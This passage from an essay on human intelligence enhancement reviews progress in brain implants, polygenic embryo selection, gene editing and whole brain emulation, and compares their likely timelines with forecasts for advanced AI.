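The closest thing to Buterin's idea today may be a feature that Neuralink tried in October 2026 with a participant in its speech trial. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes how he thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and an AI agent then carries it out on his computer. A healthy person can give the same instruction aloud.

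### How fast the field is moving

By one count, 67 people took part in trials of implanted interfaces in the roughly 25 years to the end of 2023. Neuralink implanted its device in three people in 2024, had 21 participants by late January 2026, and said in November 2026 that it had more than 30. It added 18 people in about a year and then at least ten in the next ten months, which is steady growth but not yet exponential.

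The first person to control a computer with an array of needles in his cortex had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first participant had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. Clicking speed has grown at a similar pace. In 2017 the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, and Neuralink now claims a little over 10. The number of correct words a minute that speech systems produce has barely changed since 2023, although the systems have become far more reliable.

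AI is improving on a shorter timescale. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double 15 times while the number of electrodes doubled once. The two trends measure different things, and either could stop, but the gap is large enough that it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Surgery is one reason for the slow pace. A 2023 review of 14 people with implants from BrainGate, the academic group behind several of the results above, found six serious device-related problems in a combined 33 years of use. None caused death or permanent disability, and nobody got an infection inside the skull. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such a risk, but someone who can already type has much less reason to. Neuralink says it has had no serious device-related problems, but most of its participants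 joined recently.

Implants can also lose their signal. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first participant pulled out of his brain within weeks, leaving 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working. Popular Science reported that 39 per cent of the electrodes worked in the second participant. The company changed its methods and says that signals were better in 18 of the next 20 people. It also hopes that better decoders will get more out of imperfect signals. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company has begun training shared models on its participants' recordings. In one experiment, it moved a model from one person to another with 99 per cent of the parameters unchanged, and the model performed better than the second person's existing decoder. If this works widely, new users will need less calibration.

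In the United States, nobody can yet buy a long-term implant for controlling a computer. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin the first pivotal trial of such an implant, the large trial a company normally needs before it can apply to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices well enough to become more independent. Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses that success wouldn't guarantee approval. Another company, Precision Neuroscience, got clearance in 2025 for electrodes that may stay on the brain's surface for up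 to 30 days.

In March 2026, China's regulator reportedly approved an implant called NEO for people whose hands are paralysed by a spinal injury. NEO controls a robotic glove using only eight electrodes, which rest on the membrane around the brain. A 2025 Chinese government plan calls for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three world-leading companies by 2030. Approving a simple device early may get implants to more patients, but a device with eight electrodes does not make people think faster.

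Progress so far has been much slower than the developers' own timetables. In the summer of 2025, Neuralink planned implants with 3,000 electrodes for 2026, 10,000 for 2027 and more than 25,000 for 2028. Its new pivotal trial still uses the N1, which has 1,024. The company also told investors it expected to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031, according to Bloomberg. Musk predicted in 2024 that users would beat the existing speed record by orders of magnitude within years. Two years later, Neuralink's best users were slightly ahead of a healthy person with a mouse, according to the company's published figures.

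## Biological enhancement and mind uploading

Buterin sees implants as a first step, followed by biological enhancement of the brain and eventually mind uploading. Both later steps would speed up the connection between person and computer and also change human thinking, which is the slow part of a human-computer team.

### The gain from choosing an embryo

IVF patients often have several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA from a few cells. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many people. An embryo's polygenic score adds them up:

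*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the variant's estimated effect.

Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names four companies that sell such scores: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Kirkegaard's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, which favours embryo selection, reports Herasight's own finding that its score explains 16 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among people in the UK Biobank.

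If parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain in IQ points is

15 × √(*v*/2) × *m*

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *v* is the share of variance that the score explains. Siblings' scores have about half the variance of strangers' scores, so the formula divides *v* by two. The last factor, *m*, is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so Herasight's score gives 15 × √0.08 × 1.54, or about 6.5 IQ points.

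| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 16% | Gain if it explains 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 15.3 |

Other estimates are similar. Gwern's *Embryo selection* calculated a gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016, and an upper limit of 9 for scores based on common variants. A reader of Aporia, the magazine that published Kirkegaard's article, got about 7 points from Herasight's online calculator. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and got 6 points. It adds that when someone takes an IQ test twice within a month, the results differ by 8 points on average.

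The formula assumes that any embryo the parents pick will lead to a birth, that they care only about IQ, and that the score predicts differences between siblings as accurately as differences between strangers. It may be less accurate for siblings, because differences in scores among strangers partly reflect upbringing, which siblings share. Ten embryos is also optimistic, since the average patient has four or five, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that such scores aren't ready for clinical use.

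A gain of 6.5 IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one person, but it could matter across a population. If every child gained that much and the spread of IQ stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 160 would rise from about one in 32,000 to one in 5,500. If only one child in a hundred had the treatment, that share would rise by about 5 per cent.

### Editing genes

Embryo selection can only pick from the gene combinations that two parents produce, while editing could add variants that neither parent has. *How to Make Superbabies* sets out a plan for making many heritable edits at once to improve traits ranging from diabetes risk to intelligence. If each edit added 0.3 IQ points, 100 edits would add 30.

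But a variant can predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it together with another variant that has the real effect. Such a variant is still useful for choosing an embryo, but editing it achieves nothing. If half the edits hit the wrong variant, the gain falls to 15 points. If each edit also has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, only 37 per cent of embryos would come through 100 edits unharmed. Nobody knows whether the effects of so many edits would simply add up, since no one has been born with such a combination.

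In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, in which he had tried to change one gene. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Mother Jones (2026) reports that every developed country bans or tightly restricts editing embryos.

Some ethical objections concern the children, who can't consent to the edits and would pass them on to their descendants. Parents who paid for a highly intelligent child might also put too much pressure on that child to succeed. Other critics worry that the rich would get the technology first, or point to governments that sterilised people in the name of eugenics. Supporters reply that parents, not the state, would make these choices. This is a good response to the fear of state eugenics, but it doesn't address the harm parents could do to their children by choosing badly.

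### Raising people who could solve the problem

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to promote this kind of technology. According to the project's *Human intelligence amplification*, making advanced AI safe is probably far too difficult for people alive today. The project therefore wants to delay such AI and meanwhile raise a generation smart enough to solve the problem. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* concedes that this approach may take longer than building the AI, but argues that it carries much less risk of killing everyone.

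A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* objected that a child born today won't be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhancement may be 40 or 50 years away, and getting it ten years sooner would still reduce the risk. The size of the reduction depends on how soon AI arrives. If a hostile superintelligence has a constant 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, moving the first enhanced researchers from 50 years away to 40 raises the chance that they arrive before it does from 61 to 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the increase is from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

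According to Mother Jones, Benson-Tilsen puts the odds of AI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent. On faster forecasts, his plan depends on a delay of several decades, but Buterin's chip switch would provide one or two years. Enhanced children might also grow up to build more powerful AI instead of making it safe. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen notes that he isn't a trained biologist and that his articles haven't been peer reviewed.

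Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But the treatment would have to reach billions of cells, and many of the relevant genes probably have much of their effect while the brain is developing.

### What it takes to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same behaviour as a brain by any method, while an emulation produces it through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

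Building an emulation has three stages: scanning the wiring, measuring how the cells behave, and running a model that combines the two.

To scan the wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that correcting the diagram's first version took 33 person-years. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026) announced a second diagram in September, which includes the nerve cord and has 166,700 neurons. Producing its images took seven microscopes a year.

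Mammal brains are much harder to map. In April 2025 a team published a map of the wiring in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains 523 million synapses, the connections between neurons. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the map took more than 150 scientists seven years and covers about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain.

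The cost of mapping a brain may soon fall. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that correcting the software's mistakes alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. A newer tracing program from Google cuts that labour about 80-fold, which would reduce the cost of corrections to between $90 million and $260 million. Researchers can also now swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. Schons thinks mapping a mouse brain might now take five years and $100 million, though nobody has yet mapped a whole one.

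### Measuring how the cells behave

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how the connections change with experience. To find out, researchers have to watch living cells, and no one has yet recorded all of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, capture half of them for a few minutes.

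In a mouse, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain 17 trillion, 860,000 times as many. Light also doesn't travel far through brain tissue, so microscopes can't image the deeper cells of a living animal. Researchers hope to get around this by recording neurons in small living animals, scanning the same animals' brains afterwards, and learning to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure. One team has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scanned the same fish's brain.

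Memory and learning may be the hardest part of emulating a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay written with an AI model's help, points out that nobody can track individual synapses in detail for days, because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. Drugs that slightly alter how synapses change can affect mood and memory, so an upload with slightly wrong rules for those changes might behave like someone who is on such a drug, drunk or insane.

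### The virtual fly

The best-known model of the fly's brain, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, is very simple. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same properties, and the strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses. Yet when the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts.

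In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, the fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that software passes sensations to the model brain every 15 milliseconds and turns the activity of a few neurons into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon's staff chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The fly can't learn, and what it sees has little effect on what it does.

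Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. After training, the simulated worm neurons could make the fly walk, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the animal's brain. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests checking the activity inside the model instead, such as whether it includes the known pattern that tracks which way a fly is facing.

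Researchers have also run much larger models, but without the wiring diagrams needed to make them accurate. In 2025 a team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. They guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan of one of the researchers, and the model ran 120 times slower than real time.

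| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Share of wiring mapped | all | about 0.2% | less than a millionth |
| Schons's date for an emulation | 2029 to 2034 | 2030s or 2040s | late 2040s to 2090s |
| Schons's cost | about $100 million | $1 billion to $10 billion | tens to hundreds of billions |

Schons considers the early dates and lower costs for mice and humans optimistic. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't have any particular person's memories; uploading a specific person would be harder still. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly puts human emulation a few decades away. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That seems very unlikely,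 since a US government project launched in 2023 aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

### How fast an upload could think

A person with a brain implant still thinks with neurons, which rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. An upload would not have this limit, and could think ten times faster if it ran on a computer ten times faster. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that Michael Andregg of Eon expects digital minds to be much faster than brains because transistors are faster than neurons.

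The first uploads would probably be much slower than that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs just to hold its synapses in memory. The model would have to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips would have to finish one update before starting the next. They would have 20 microseconds for each update at five times human speed, but only one microsecond at 100 times, which is about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back. The essay therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed, 200 times slower than Buterin's superintelligence. Simpler models or specialised chips might raise the limit, but nobody knows how much detail a model can leave out and still be the same mind.

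Uploading would also change what defenders have to protect. Buterin points out that an uploaded person could survive a physical attack by keeping backups. But they would be software, so an intruder could copy, edit or delete them. Uploads could also be dangerous themselves if they become very fast. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that an uploaded human would probably share most human values, but that one who thought very fast and could rewrite their own mind would be very powerful and cut off from everyone else.

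### Copies of people

Current methods can scan a brain in enough detail only by destroying it, so people would need to decide beforehand whether the copy would be them. Suppose a hospital scans Anna and runs the result on two computers. Both copies remember being Anna, and neither has a better claim to be her. They can't both be the same person as Anna, because they aren't the same person as each other.

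The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity isn't what matters. In his view, if Anna's memories and character continue, she has what she should want from survival. Others think that Anna died on the operating table and that two new people began. The answer makes little difference to defence, because a copy with Anna's skills and values would do the same work whether or not it is Anna.

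Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about what happens when such copies compete. Hanson calls uploads "ems" and assumes they arrive before AI systems with human abilities. Employers would mostly copy a few hundred very productive people. Suppose an em earns $60 an hour and costs $20 an hour to run. Anyone can make money by running another copy, so the number of ems grows until competition drives the wage down to about $20, a subsistence wage that pays only for the em's hardware. Ems would spend most of their waking lives at work, but Hanson doesn't consider this a nightmare, since they could live in comfortable virtual surroundings and never go hungry. People with bodies couldn't compete for jobs and would have to live on investments.

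At first, the cost of running an upload would prevent this. An upload on 20,000 rented GPUs would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 for each hour of human thinking if it ran five times as fast as a person. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the price would have to fall 40-fold to match that. If AI systems can do the same work for less by then, wages could fall below the cost of running an upload, and most uploads would have no jobs. They would then depend on property or someone's goodwill, which is close to the position Buterin wants people to avoid.

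### Which comes first

AI will probably arrive before biological enhancement or mind uploading is ready. Amodei has one of the faster forecasts, warning that AI agents might take over the internet within a year. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AI with general human abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Slower forecasts include Benson-Tilsen's and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The survey predates most of the recent progress, and many of the researchers might give an earlier date now.

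| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI with general human abilities, fast forecast | 2031 to 2036 |
| Mouse emulation (Schons) | 2030s or 2040s |
| AI better and cheaper at every task, slow forecast | 2047 |
| A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 starts research | 2047 to 2052 |
| Human emulation (Schons) | late 2040s to 2090s |
| A child edited in 2035, if editing is ready by then, starts research | 2055 to 2060 |

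If AI progress is as slow as some forecasters expect, the first children from selected embryos and the first human emulation might arrive at about the same time as superintelligence. They will arrive more than ten years after it if the forecasters who expect fast progress are right.

AI could also speed up this research by finding the genetic variants that matter and designing safer editing tools, but the children would still take 20 years to grow up. Uploading has no such fixed wait, so AI could speed it up much more. Schons is still sceptical, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with superintelligent help, the first upload would take six months if everything went right, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months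 to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a person's brain. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes.

On that estimate, the AI that makes uploading possible would exist for about a year before the first upload. If it was hostile, it would probably need less than a year to attack. Uploads could therefore help only if that AI was safe and people built nothing stronger before then. Buterin's pause might be just long enough for that, but it would stop up to 99 per cent of the world's AI chips. According to the essay, the remaining 1 per cent could run about 50 uploads in 2027. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 250 people.
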